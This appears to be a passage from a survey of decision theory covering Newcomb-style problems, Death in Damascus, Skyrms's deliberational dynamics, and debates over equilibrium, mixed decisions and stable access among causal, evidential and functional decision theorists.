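In the first choice, the predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it expected her to go. She is 75% confident that it expected her to stay, so staying looks worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and going 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. As she leans towards staying, she becomes surer that the $10 is in Hoboken. In the second choice, the predictor has paid $20 into her bank account if it expected her to stay, and she can collect another $5 by going to Secaucus. Going is better by $5 whatever the predictor expected. As she settles on going, she becomes less confident that the $20 is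 in her account. CDT therefore advises her to stay in the first case and go in the second, and she acts on different credences in each.

If she faces both choices at once, she has one new choice with the prizes added together:

| | Predictor expected her to stay | Predictor expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Hoboken | 30 | 0 |
| Go to Secaucus | 25 | 20 |

Going is no longer better in both columns, so this isn't a Newcomb problem, and a two-boxer can choose either option without inconsistency. Fusco's defence succeeds if prizes can rationally change what agents expect to do. Anyone who accepts the strong crowding-out thesis has to reject the defence, because on that thesis agents have no act credences for prizes to change.

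Fusco favours ratifiability. In the first New Jersey choice, she allows the trip to Secaucus even though it looks worse at the start, because a woman well on her way there would be confident of finding $15.

### A binding first stage

In all these cases one choice settles everything. Arif Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem has two stages, and the first is final before the second begins. An agent takes one box or two, but the transparent box is empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise. Before opening it, the agent must bet on the predictor. A bet that the prediction was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The total payoffs are:

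| Plan | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | 125 | −75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | 75 | 75 |
| Take two, bet "right" | 25 | 25 |
| Take two, bet "wrong" | 175 | −25 |

Suppose the predictor is 80% accurate. Once the agent has taken its boxes, betting "right" is worth 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 75 = 5 and betting "wrong" is worth −5, so EDT and CDT both recommend betting "right". But whatever the prediction was, each plan that ends with this bet pays $50 less than the plan with the opposite choice at both stages. Two-boxers often object that one-boxers could have done better whatever the predictor did. Ahmed argues that the same objection applies to people who follow CDT through both stages.

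The agent's first choice depends on what it expects to do at the second stage. If it knows that it will bet "right", both choices are ratifiable, and its initial opinion determines which one it makes. As it leans towards taking one box, its credence that the predictor expected this approaches 0.8, and the expected value of taking one box approaches 0.8 × 125 − 0.2 × 75 = 85, compared with 25 for taking two. As it leans towards taking two boxes, the expected value of taking one approaches −35, while that of taking two remains 25.

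Neal points out that if an agent instead plans both stages together, CDT rules out the two plans that are always $50 worse, leaving "take one, bet wrong" and "take two, bet wrong". The first is worth $75. The second looks worth $135 when the agent leans towards one box, but only $15 when it leans towards two, so the agent keeps changing its mind.

To see how this would end, Neal imagines a display showing "1" or "2", a button that switches it, and a clock that makes the displayed choice final at a moment the agent can't foresee. The agent keeps pressing the button, so its final choice is effectively random, although it never decided to randomise. To be right more than 75% of the time, the predictor would have to foresee when each press will come, which might depend on a passing thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair. Neal concludes that no ordinary predictor could set up this problem.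 A predictor who simulated the agent's thoughts in detail perhaps could. An agent who might be the simulation would have only one ratifiable plan, "take one, bet right", which is worth close to 125 and which EDT also recommends.

Neal's impossibility argument depends on people planning both stages as if their later selves were sure to follow through. Ahmed holds that an agent who could bind its later self would face a different problem from the one he poses. Without that power, "take two, bet wrong" isn't an option at the first stage, so an agent who ends up $50 worse off hasn't passed up anything it could have chosen. An agent with that power would avoid the certain $50 loss, but with an 80% accurate predictor, none of the four plans would be ratifiable.

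## How do probabilities shift as an agent deliberates?

The man in Damascus has no ratifiable option, so whichever city he leans towards, he soon has a reason to lean back. How far he leans each time and whether the swings die out depend on how he uses expected utility calculations to revise his opinion about what he will do. Skyrms (1990) models this mathematically in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*.

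### One turn of the loop

An agent in the model begins with a credence in each of its options, which together make up its *state of indecision*. It then repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the expected utility of each option from its current credences about the world.
2. Calculate the expected utility of the *status quo*, which is the average of the options' expected utilities, weighted by the act credences.
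3. Raise its credence in options that beat the status quo, at the expense of the others.
4. Work out what the new act credences indicate about the world, and start again.

If the man's credence that he will flee to Aleppo is q, staying is worth 1 + 8q and fleeing is worth 8 − 8q. At q = 0.5, staying is worth 5, fleeing 4, and the status quo 4.5. Because staying is worth more than the status quo, he becomes more confident that he will stay. This lowers q, so at step 4 staying looks worse than it did before.

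Why doesn't he simply stay as soon as he sees that 5 is more than 4? Skyrms's answer, as Pacuit (2012) presents it in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, is that an agent who thinks further calculation might change its decision should keep calculating, as long as doing so has no downside.

### Rules that seek the good

Skyrms doesn't prescribe how far the credences should move in step 3. He requires only that the agent's rule *seek the good*, which means that:

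- it raises the credence in an option only if that option is better than the status quo
- if any options are better than the status quo, it raises their total credence

A deliberational equilibrium is a state that another turn of the loop would leave unchanged. All rules that seek the good have the same equilibria, which are the states where no option beats the status quo. The second condition forces a change whenever an option beats the status quo, and the first forbids a change when none does. Since the status quo is a weighted average, equilibrium requires every option to which the agent gives any credence to be tied for best.

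Skyrms proved that at least one equilibrium exists whenever small changes in the act credences make only small changes in the credences about the world. In Damascus, for example, fleeing is better at q = 0 and staying is better at q = 1, so they must tie somewhere in between, as they do at q = 0.4375.

### The Nash rule and the Darwin rule

Skyrms adapted one rule from John Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium:

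new p(A) = (k · p(A) + cov(A)) / (k + Σ cov)

Here cov(A), the "covetability" of A, is the amount by which A's expected utility exceeds that of the status quo, or 0 if it doesn't. Σ cov is the sum of the covetabilities of all the options. The positive number k is the index of caution, and a larger k means smaller steps. At q = 0.5, staying has a covetability of 0.5 and fleeing has none. With k = 10, the new credence in fleeing is (10 × 0.5 + 0) / (10 + 0.5), or about 0.476.

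The other main rule comes from evolutionary biology, where a strategy spreads through a population if it does better than average. Skyrms calls it the Darwin rule:

new p(A) = p(A) × U(A) / U(status quo)

This takes the man from 0.5 to 0.5 × 4 / 4.5, or about 0.444.

The two rules treat poor options differently. Suppose three options are worth 10, 4 and 1, and the agent has credence 1/3 in each, so the status quo is worth 5. The Nash rule with k = 10 gives new credences of 0.556, 0.222 and 0.222, because it treats all options below the status quo alike. The Darwin rule gives 0.667, 0.267 and 0.067.

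The two rules also give different results when the agent is certain. If the man is certain that he will stay, fleeing looks better by 7, and the Nash rule with k = 10 raises his credence in fleeing from 0 to 0.41. The Darwin rule leaves it at 0 because it multiplies the existing credence. Strictly speaking, the Darwin rule therefore doesn't seek the good when a credence is 0 or 1. Skyrms counted this in its favour, because ordinary Bayesian updating never revises such credences either. He also thought that an agent who is sure what it will do has no need to deliberate, which is close to the weak crowding-out thesis.

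Both rules depend on arbitrary features of the utility scale. If we multiply all the man's utilities by 10, his preferences stay the same, but the Nash rule with k = 10 moves his probability from 0.5 to 0.333 in one step. Multiplication doesn't affect the Darwin rule, but the rule needs a scale without negative utilities, and adding a positive constant slows it down. If every outcome were worth 100 more, it would move his probability only from 0.5 to 0.498.

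### The man thinks it over

The table follows the man's credence that he will flee under the Nash rule, for three degrees of caution:

| Step | k = 10 | k = 2 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.400 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.463 | 0.492 | 0.684 |
| 3 | 0.454 | 0.405 | 0.185 |
| 4 | 0.449 | 0.484 | 0.810 |
| 5 | 0.445 | 0.410 | 0.139 |
| 6 | 0.443 | 0.478 | 0.832 |

With k = 10 he approaches 0.4375 steadily from above. With k = 2 he overshoots each time, but by less and less. With k = 1 the swings grow until he alternates forever between about 0.13 and 0.83. All three columns have the same payoffs, starting point and equilibrium, and differ only in step size. For these payoffs, swings around the tie die out only if k is above about 1.9.

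The hasty man goes wrong because he shifts his probability too much after each calculation. At step 1 he calculates that fleeing is better than staying, which is true at q = 0.333, but he then jumps to q = 0.684, where it is no longer true. If he had to leave at step 6, he would be 83% confident that he would flee, even though staying was worth 7.7 and fleeing only 1.3.

According to Armendt, a man who adjusts his credences continuously is sure to reach the equilibrium without swinging. If he adjusts them in discrete steps, convergence is still guaranteed under plausible conditions, such as steps that shrink over time. Skyrms later studied rules of this kind, which count each round of thought as one more observation. Suppose the man tallies how often each city has come out best, and sets q at (n + 1) / (N + 2), where fleeing has come out best in n of N rounds. His credence then goes 0.5,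 0.333, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.429, and the swings shrink because each new round counts for less.

### Being undecided is not tossing a coin

At the equilibrium the man is slightly more confident that he will stay than that he will flee, even though the two options tie. The journey makes fleeing a little less attractive, so the options can tie only if he thinks Death is a little more likely to be in Damascus, and he thinks that only if he considers himself more likely to stay.

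This state differs from a decision to toss a biased coin that sends him to Aleppo with probability 0.4375, even though both have a value of 4.5 in the model. While he is undecided, he still believes that Death has probably foreseen whatever he ends up doing, so his credence that he will survive is only 0.1. If he instead used a coin whose outcome Death couldn't foresee, and Death was 55% likely to be in Damascus, his chance of surviving would be 0.5625 × 0.45 + 0.4375 × 0.55, or about 49%.

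The two have the same expected utility only because CDT ignores what going to each city would indicate about Death, and this equality doesn't make a state of mind a chance device.

Skyrms calls the coin the "default mixed act". In *Dynamic Deliberation*, Harper (1993) interprets its probabilities as the best estimate of what the agent would do if it had to choose in that state. Skyrms was uncomfortable with game theory's traditional view that people let a random device make such choices, and was attracted to treating the probabilities as beliefs.

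### When the starting point matters

In Newcomb's problem, a causal deliberator who starts with any mixture of inclinations ends up almost certain to take both boxes, because that option is always worth $1,000 more. In Death in Damascus, the starting point doesn't matter either, as long as the man adjusts his inclinations gradually enough and doesn't begin with a certainty that his rule can't revise.

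The nice demon, by contrast, creates an unstable equilibrium, from which even the slightest departure grows. If the demon never errs and an agent has credence p in taking the first option, that option is worth p and the second is worth 2(1 − p), so the equilibrium is at p = 2/3, where the two tie. An agent who starts at 0.7 finds the first option better and, under the Darwin rule, moves to 0.73. One who starts at 0.6 moves to 0.53 and ends up taking the second.

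The result can also depend on how the agent updates in step 4 of the loop. We have assumed that the man holds fixed how strongly each act indicates where Death is. Joyce calls this "free" updating and contrasts it with "constrained" updating, in which the agent holds fixed how likely each act is in each state of the world. In his example of the would-be assassin who may have a brain lesion, she ends with a credence of 0.60 that she will shoot under free updating and 0.40 under constrained updating. In both cases her credence that she has the lesion is 0.5, because the options tie only at that value.

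If the man in Damascus used constrained updating, he would always end with credence 0.55 that Death was coming to Damascus, but his final act credence would depend on where he started. Starting at q = 0.5, he would finish at 0.46, and starting at 0.2, he would finish at about 0.33. Joyce is inclined towards constrained updating, which suits an agent who regards its choices as partly an effect of the lesion, but he admits that he has no principled argument against free updating.

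### Two people thinking about each other

In a game, a player is uncertain about the choice of another person who is also deliberating. In *Dynamic Models of Rational Deliberation in Games*, Pacuit gives the example of Ann and Bob, a married couple each choosing between an Indian and a French restaurant without being able to talk. If both choose the Indian one, Ann gets a payoff of 2 and Bob gets 1. If both choose the French one, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 2. If they choose different restaurants, both get 0.

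Ann starts with credence 0.2 that she will go to the Indian restaurant, and Bob starts with credence 0.9 that he will. Each knows the other's credences. For Ann, the Indian restaurant has an expected value of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and the French one 0.1. For Bob, the Indian restaurant has an expected value of 0.2 and the French one 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. If each immediately chose the option with the higher expected value, Ann would go to the Indian restaurant and Bob to the French one, and both would eat alone.

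Suppose instead that both follow the Nash rule with k = 10. After one step, Ann's credence in the Indian restaurant rises to 0.30 and Bob's falls to 0.80. Each can work out the other's new credence by doing the other's calculation, which Skyrms calls updating by emulation. If they continue, both settle on the Indian restaurant. When both are equally cautious, they settle on the favourite of whoever starts out more confident of going to their own. Here that is Ann, who starts at 0.2 while Bob starts at 0.1. If they start out exactly equal, each ends up with credence 2/3 in going to their own favourite, and they meet only 4/9 of the time.

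All three of these end points are Nash equilibria, in which neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. Skyrms proved that, under strong assumptions, the joint deliberational equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria. The players must use rules that seek the good and update by emulation. Their starting credences, rules and way of updating must also be common knowledge, because otherwise Ann couldn't follow Bob's thinking from one step to the next.

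Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, showed that common knowledge that both players are rational implies only that each player's choice is best given some belief about what a rational opponent might do. Ann may go to the Indian restaurant expecting Bob there while he goes to the French one expecting her, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

Following a shared signal can be better for the couple than always choosing the same restaurant. Suppose their past habits incline them at first towards Indian food on rainy days and French food on dry ones. Deliberation then strengthens both inclinations, so they always meet. If it rains half the time, each gets 1.5 on average. This is a correlated equilibrium, like the one at the traffic light. Peter Vanderschraaf and Skyrms discuss this kind of case in *Deliberational Correlated Equilibria* (1993).

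Nau and McCardle (1990) argue that rationality requires players to reach such an equilibrium, using a principle that extends the ban on sure losses from one person's bets to a whole group's. They derive a weaker version of the common prior from this principle instead of assuming a common prior. Levi's *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium* discusses an opposing argument by Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey that no standard of Bayesian rationality specifies what to believe about other players. On this view, whether Bob is rational, or thinks Ann is, is an ordinary question of fact. This seems right about most real opponents, and it means that Skyrms's theorem is about people who already know each other extraordinarily well.

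### Bad places to end up

The rule can also determine which equilibrium the players reach. Harper discusses a game with the structure of a threat, which we can picture as a gangster telling a shopkeeper to pay or lose his shop. The shopkeeper's utility comes first in each cell:

| | Gangster burns the shop if refused | Gangster backs down if refused |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper pays | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1 |
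| Shopkeeper refuses | 0, 0 | 1, 0.5 |

The gangster gains nothing by burning the shop, so the sensible outcome is that the shopkeeper refuses and the gangster backs down. The Darwin rule leads to this outcome if the credences that the shopkeeper will refuse and that the gangster would back down both start at 0.5. After three steps, the first credence is 0.62 and the second is 0.78.

The Darwin rule can fail to reach this outcome even from a start at which the threat isn't certain, contrary to what Harper says. If the credences in refusing and in backing down both start at 0.1, the credence in refusing falls to 0.02 and then to 0.005, while the credence in backing down barely rises above 0.1. The gangster has a reason to back down only if the shopkeeper might refuse, and that possibility almost disappears before the gangster has changed his mind. From the same start, under the Nash rule with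 a large k, the credence in refusing falls only to about 0.075 before backing down becomes the more likely response, and then the credence in refusing climbs. Pacuit likewise notes that the Darwin rule can end in the bad equilibrium in this kind of game, but the Nash rule cannot.

Tiny changes to the payoffs matter too. If staying ready to burn the shop lowers the gangster's payoff by 0.01 even when the shopkeeper pays, the bad equilibrium vanishes. If backing down lowers his payoff by 0.01 instead, the bad equilibrium becomes stable. Greg Lauro and Huttegger call this sensitivity structural instability in *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory* (2020). Because of it, a description of the choice doesn't determine even the broad features of how deliberation will go.

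In another of Harper's games, both rules go wrong from what looks like the most neutral start. Ann can stop, which gives both players 0.6, or she can secretly move left or right and let Bob guess which. Bob gets 0.6 for a correct guess and 0.4 for a wrong one. Ann's utilities are:

| | Bob guesses left | Bob guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann moves left | 1 | 0 |
| Ann moves right | 0.8 | 0.2 |

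If both begin with equal credences, moving either way is worth 0.5 to Ann, less than the sure 0.6 she gets by stopping, so she drifts towards stopping. Left and right stay equally likely, so Bob never learns to favour either guess. Harper thinks they should do better. If Bob expected Ann to move right, she would get only 0.2 by doing so, which is worse than stopping. If she moves at all, Bob should therefore infer that she has gone left, and she can safely do so for 1. This inference comes from thinking about the game as a whole. Skyrms's players can't make it by following their rule, so it would have to shape their starting credences.

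The results also change if people deliberate only with their neighbours. J. McKenzie Alexander shows in *Local interactions and the dynamics of rational deliberation* that they may settle into states that match no Nash equilibrium of the game. In one of his simulations, two groups of three people, joined by a single link, choose between boxing and ballet. The first group starts with credence 0.7 in boxing and the second with 0.4. The first group settles on boxing. Two members of the second group settle on ballet, and the third stays undecided, with credence 0.41 in boxing.

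### What justifies the changes?

The man in Damascus gets no new information from outside while he thinks. In a passage that Harper quotes, Skyrms says that "it is computation, not perception, that generates the new information". The same thing happens in ordinary arithmetic. Someone who multiplies 37 by 43 learns that the answer is 1,591, although it followed from what they already knew.

Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, argues that the result of such a calculation is evidence like any other. He compares an agent who ignores it to a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at one already in her hand. Suppose an agent believes that it is free to choose and that it maximises expected utility. If it discovers that an option it thought it was unlikely to take is currently its best, it has a reason to become more confident that it will take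 it.

This supports the direction of each change but not its size. To apply Bayes' theorem, the man would need to know how likely his latest result was if he was going to flee and if he was going to stay. Pacuit points out that Skyrms's deliberators have no such probabilities. The Darwin rule is equivalent to Bayes' theorem if these probabilities are proportional to the expected utilities of the two acts. But expected utilities have no natural zero, so it is hard to see why anyone's probabilities should be proportional to them.

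Step 4 has a better justification when one person is deliberating alone. Jeffrey's rule covers changes of credence that fall short of certainty. The agent keeps its conditional credences P(K | A) fixed and recalculates P(K) from its new act credences, as the man does when he sets his credence that Death goes to Damascus at 0.9 − 0.8q. Harper shows that emulation doesn't fit this rule. If the shopkeeper learned about the gangster only by noticing his own growing inclination to refuse, then between the second and third steps his credence that the gangster would back down, given a refusal, would have to be an impossible 1.2. So he must be learning from his reconstruction of the gangster's thinking. Skyrms replies that changes of credence can be coherent even if we leave their source unexplained, but the shopkeeper can't work out from this how large the changes should be.

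An agent who knows its own rule faces a further problem. At q = 0.5, with k = 10, the man can foresee that one more step will take him to 0.476. By van Fraassen's Reflection principle, his credence should already be 0.476. The same argument applies at 0.476 and at every later step, and stops applying only at 0.4375. Joyce accepts a similar conclusion. He says that perfectly rational agents are always in equilibrium and that only less than perfect ones have to reason their way there. In his 2009 talk he calls the language of deliberation "a crutch". But the caution index matters a great deal for agents who do have to deliberate, and neither their evidence nor their utilities determine what it should be.

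## What should you do when deliberation does not settle on one option?

A deliberator who reaches equilibrium may still not know what to do, because the options they are torn between are then equally good. Philosophers disagree about whether the deliberator may choose any of these options, and whether they had to reach equilibrium before choosing. Much of the dispute concerns Andy Egan's example of a would-be assassin who may have a brain lesion that would make her miss.

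### Should the assassin shoot?

By CDT, holding fire is worth 0 and shooting is worth 10 − 20ℓ, where ℓ is her credence that she has the lesion. Let s be her credence that she will shoot. If her conditional credences in the lesion stay at Joyce's figures of 0.75 if she shoots and 0.125 if she doesn't, then

ℓ = 0.75s + 0.125(1 − s) = 0.125 + 0.625s

| Credence that she will shoot (s) | Credence that she has the lesion (ℓ) | U(shoot) |
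|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 7.5 |
| 0.28 (her starting point) | 0.3 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −5 |

Egan argues that CDT wrongly requires her to shoot, and his objection relies on the 4 in the second row. He described CDT as the rule of doing whatever has the best expected outcome, "holding fixed our initial views" about what causes what.

Causal decision theorists reply that their theory has no such restriction. Armendt points out that Egan combines two different moments in the woman's deliberation. CDT recommends shooting while she thinks she probably won't shoot. She confidently expects to miss only once she is leaning heavily towards shooting, and by then CDT recommends holding fire. Armendt suspects that people have the intuition against shooting because they follow her deliberation for one step and then stop. If she went on, she would notice that people who hold fire usually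 lack the lesion, and shooting would look good again.

This disposes of Egan's argument as he stated it, but it doesn't tell the assassin what to do.

### Mix, pick or just act

Frank Arntzenius thinks that a rational person should never be able to foresee regretting a decision. The assassin would regret shooting and would regret holding fire, so he proposes that she make a *mixed decision*, in which she chooses a probability for each act. On his view, acting while she is 60% confident that she will shoot is the same as making the mixed decision to shoot with probability 0.6. At that level of confidence both acts are worth 0, so he values the mixture at 0 too, and she has no reason to wish she had decided differently.

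Joyce arrives at the same equilibrium without forbidding regret. He mainly requires her to use all the freely available evidence about what her acts would cause, including evidence from her own deliberation. In his 2009 talk, he adds that she should act on her expected utilities only if they are consistent with her being confident that she will do what is best. At first they aren't, because she thinks she probably won't shoot, and shooting seems best to her only while she thinks that.

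At the equilibrium, Joyce permits her to shoot, hold fire or toss a coin. She knows that she will regret either act, but she doesn't know whether the regret will be *warranted*, meaning that it would still be appropriate if she knew all the relevant facts. Her regret is warranted if she shoots and has the lesion, or if she holds fire and lacks it. Her credence that she has the lesion is 0.5, and either mistake would leave her 10 worse off than the other act, so the two prospects cancel out. Joyce thinks that treating regret as a further drawback would count it twice.

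Armendt drops the requirement of equilibrium. He thinks CDT correctly evaluates the options at every moment by the agent's current credences. Deliberation can end because she is tired, is interrupted or has reached a tie, and the rational act is whichever is best by her credences at that moment.

| | When may she act? | What may she do at the equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Arntzenius | At the equilibrium | Make the mixed decision |
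| Joyce | Once no free evidence is left, which here means at the equilibrium | Either act, or any mixture |
| Armendt | Whenever deliberation ends | Either act, or any mixture |

Armendt thinks she should shoot if a guard is about to enter the room while she is at her starting point. He expects Joyce to agree that people may act before equilibrium when further thought has serious enough drawbacks, so their views are close in practice. Armendt also argues that few people could calculate the equilibrium of a complicated choice. Anyone who recognises this kind of choice can skip the calculation and just pick, since it would end in a tie.

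Many people will still feel that shooting is wrong. Joyce suspects this feeling comes from a familiar bias, because holding fire looks like leaving things as they are and shooting looks like a gamble. He suggests a version in which the tyrant is on his way to murder ten innocent people, and the assassin can save them only by killing him. Some people are then less comfortable with holding fire, although the choice has the same structure.

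Suppose that 99.9% of people with the lesion shoot, and only 0.1% of people without it do. With the same payoffs, the options still tie when ℓ is 0.5. Anyone who then shoots should be 99.9% sure of missing, yet Joyce still permits shooting because almost everyone who holds fire passes up a shot that would have hit. His position is consistent but hard to accept, since a person who knows that people like her almost always make things worse by shooting seems to have a good reason not to shoot. Allowing her credences to change during deliberation refutes Egan's claim that CDT *requires* her to shoot, but it doesn't answer the complaint that CDT permits it.

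### What is a mixed decision worth?

Arntzenius's solution works only if the mixed decision is as good as the acts it mixes. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that it often isn't. He imagines that you have arranged to adopt two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are certainly the same species and equally likely to be cats or dogs. A friend proposes a $100 bet on Tim's species. If Tom is a cat, you must bet that Tim is a dog, and if Tom is a dog, you must bet that Tim is a cat. Either bet would be fair on its own, so the friend averages the two and declares the whole arrangement fair, although you are certain to lose.

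Plommer thinks Arntzenius makes the friend's mistake. Suppose a game-show host has put $100 in whichever of two boxes he predicted you wouldn't open, and he is never wrong. You get an extra $10 for opening box A. At the equilibrium, you are 55% confident that you will open A, so you are 45% confident that the $100 is in A. Opening A looks worth $45 + $10 = $55, and so does opening B. But the mixed decision is worth only $5.50, from a 55% chance of the extra $10, because the box you open will be empty.

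The same correction applies to the assassin. At s = 0.6, the chance that she shoots and has the lesion is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, and the chance that she shoots without it is 0.15. The mixed decision is worth 0.15 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = −3, while each act on its own still looks worth 0. She would regret the mixture as soon as she had made it, and she would regret whichever act it led to. Finding herself shooting, for example, would be evidence that she had the lesion.

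Averaging is correct if the host can foresee only the probabilities you settle on, and not which box you will open. It would also be correct if the assassin tossed a coin unconnected to her brain. For cases where the final act is itself evidence, Plommer tentatively sides with Joyce. Joyce asks the assassin only to use all her evidence, and doesn't promise that she will avoid regret.

### When being undecided is dangerous

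Brian Skyrms's proof that deliberation always has an equilibrium assumes that a state of indecision is worth the average of the options. Schwarz's *Decision problems without equilibria* describes cases where this assumption is false. Suppose Death foresees only 60% of firm decisions, but always foresees where an undecided person will end up. Survival is worth 10, and travelling doesn't change that. A firm decision gives the man in Damascus a 40% chance of survival, and so an expected value of 4, while remaining undecided has an expected value of 0.

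He has no stable state left. When he is evenly undecided, each city looks worth 5, which is better than staying undecided. When he has firmly decided on Aleppo, it looks worth 4 and Damascus looks worth 6. A rule that permits only ratifiable options and stable states of indecision therefore permits nothing.

One could reply that being undecided just means having certain credences, with no further process for Death to foresee. Schwarz answers with a case in which Death's sister watches the man and will kill him at once if he ends his deliberation unsure of what he will do. An equilibrium theory that ignores her leads him into that state of mind, the only one certain to kill him. Such theories assume that the state in which deliberation ends does no harm in itself. This is an idealisation even in ordinary life, where an unmade decision can keep someone awake at night.

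In a comment on the post, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow warns against treating indecision as a further option. If it were one, an equilibrium theory might require the man to end up undecided between the two cities and also forbid him to choose indecision. Schwarz agrees that indecision isn't an option but insists that any theory that recommends it must take its disadvantages into account.

He isn't sure what to say about the man. Perhaps every choice is irrational, decision theory gives no verdict, the verdict is indeterminate, or such cases need a backup rule. He is tempted to say that the man should firmly choose a city, no matter which. This seems right, and Armendt's view fits it best, because the man may act on his current credences before the sister notices that he is wavering.

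### Paying for a coin

Arif Ahmed's case, in which the man may pay a small fee to let an unpredictable coin choose his city, raises a related difficulty. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) works out a version with larger sums, in which survival is worth $1,000,000, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000, and Death's predictions are never wrong. A causal deliberator reaches equilibrium when he is 50.05% confident that he will stay. Someone then offers him a truly random coin for $1.

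| | By CDT at the equilibrium | What he actually expects if he does it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 499,500 | 0 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 499,500 | −1,000 |
| Buy the coin | 499,499 | 499,499 |

CDT therefore recommends saving the dollar, although the man is certain that he will die without the coin and has an even chance of living with it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "wildly irrational". They blame the way a causal decision theorist imagines acting differently: he changes his own location but leaves Death's the same. They think he should treat his choice as the result of a procedure that Death has also worked through, so that if he chose differently, the entry in the appointment book would be different too. *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses Ahmed's case to argue for the same theory, and directs the objection at Joyce's account in particular.

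Schwarz's reply, in *Dicing with death*, is that Ahmed's argument neglects how the man's credences move. Since the man can't settle on either city, he ends up undecided, and something other than deliberation has to break the tie. His prospects then depend on what Death can foresee. With survival worth 10 and no travel cost, Schwarz distinguishes four cases:

| What Death can foresee | Average result for the causal decision theorist, who stays undecided | Average result for the evidential decision theorist |
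|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − fee |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 − fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The top two rows seem to favour CDT, but only on the assumption that the man can't choose to stay undecided, which evidential decision theorists needn't accept. If he could choose it, staying undecided would be good news in those rows, and evidential decision theorists would choose it too.

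The third row is Ahmed's own case, which Schwarz admits is awkward. If Death can foresee how indecision ends, being undecided means certain death, so it isn't an equilibrium. Planning to toss the coin isn't an equilibrium either. A man who is sure he will toss it has no idea where Death will be, so going straight to Aleppo seems to offer the same chance of survival without the fee.

Schwarz defends CDT by supposing that the fee for the coin is the loss of both arms. EDT still recommends the coin, but a man about to lose his arms could reasonably wonder why he shouldn't simply go to Aleppo. This makes the coin less obviously right when the fee is so severe, but it does little to defend CDT when the coin costs $1, since the man also knows that Death will have foreseen it if he does go there. Schwarz also suggests that a backup rule could rank states that aren't equilibria by their actual prospects,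 which would put deciding to toss the coin first.

### Forty dollars for certain

Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, present a choice in which the neglected option carries no risk at all. An envelope contains $40. Boxes A and B contain $100 between them, and a predictor called the Frustrater has divided the money according to what it expected the agent to take:

| | A predicted | B predicted | Envelope predicted |
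|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Take B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Take the envelope | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Whatever the agent's credences, the expected utilities of the two boxes add up to 100, so at least one box is worth 50 or more and the envelope is never best by CDT. Deliberation doesn't help, because leaning towards the envelope only makes both boxes look better. Suppose the Frustrater is right 90% of the time and divides its errors evenly between the other two predictions. A person who takes a box then gets 0.05 × 100 + 0.05 × 50 = $7.50 on average, compared with $40 from the envelope.

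Spencer and Wells give an everyday parallel. A commuter can drive home on either of two highways or take a ferry. Each day, one highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but which highway is faster varies. Commuters think alike, so whichever highway she chooses will probably be the crowded one, and she should surely take the ferry.

They explain why by considering what can guide an agent. Suppose a firefighter calculates the expected utility of entering a burning building by each of three doors, then loses her notes. She remembers that the middle door is worth 9 and that the other two are worth 10 and 0, but not which is which. She should take the middle door, even though another has a higher expected utility, because she can't tell which door that is.

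The agent facing the Frustrater can work out which box has the highest expected utility, but she loses this knowledge if she acts on it. Spencer and Wells therefore hold that people must maximise causal expected utility only when they have *stable access* to it. An agent has stable access to a quantity if she is in a position to know that a particular option maximises it, and would still be in that position on the supposition that she takes that option. In Newcomb's problem, she has stable access to causal expected utility, because taking both boxes remains best when she supposes that she will. With the Frustrater she doesn't, because supposing that she takes A makes B look better.

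Spencer and Wells reject the rule that an agent must take a ratifiable option whenever there is one, though the view above sounds like that rule. They cite Skyrms's case of three shells, J, K and L. J pays $1 if the predictor expected the agent to choose it, and nothing otherwise. K and L pay nothing if the predictor expected J. Otherwise, whichever of the two it expected pays $9 and the other pays $10. Only J is ratifiable, but it would be absurd to take $1 when either of the others would almost certainly pay $9.

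An equilibrium theorist could answer that being evenly undecided between K and L is also stable, since each then looks worth $9.50. This answer works only if the predictor can't foresee how the indecision will end. If the predictor can foresee this, the undecided agent expects $9, each shell looks better to her than her present indecision, and the only equilibrium left is the dismal one.

The idea of stable access explains well why CDT gives such poor guidance here, but it isn't by itself a rule for what to do instead. The assassin and the man in Damascus also lack stable access to causal expected utility. Spencer and Wells propose that such agents should maximise the most causally fine-grained kind of expected value they have stable access to, and leave the details to another paper.

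### Is it only risk aversion?

In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) argues that people prefer the envelope because it is safe. He uses Lara Buchak's theory, in which an agent starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability p of doing at least that well. Weighting by p² gives unlikely gains much less weight than weighting by p would.

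Suppose her credence is 0.5 that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and 0.25 that it predicted each box. If she takes A, she has a 75% chance of at least $50 and a 25% chance of $100, so A is worth 0.75² × 50 + 0.25² × 50 = 31.25. The envelope is worth 40, so she can take it without abandoning CDT. If she keeps deliberating, and the Frustrater is as reliable as before, she reaches an equilibrium where she is about 85% confident of taking the envelope and 7% confident of taking each box.

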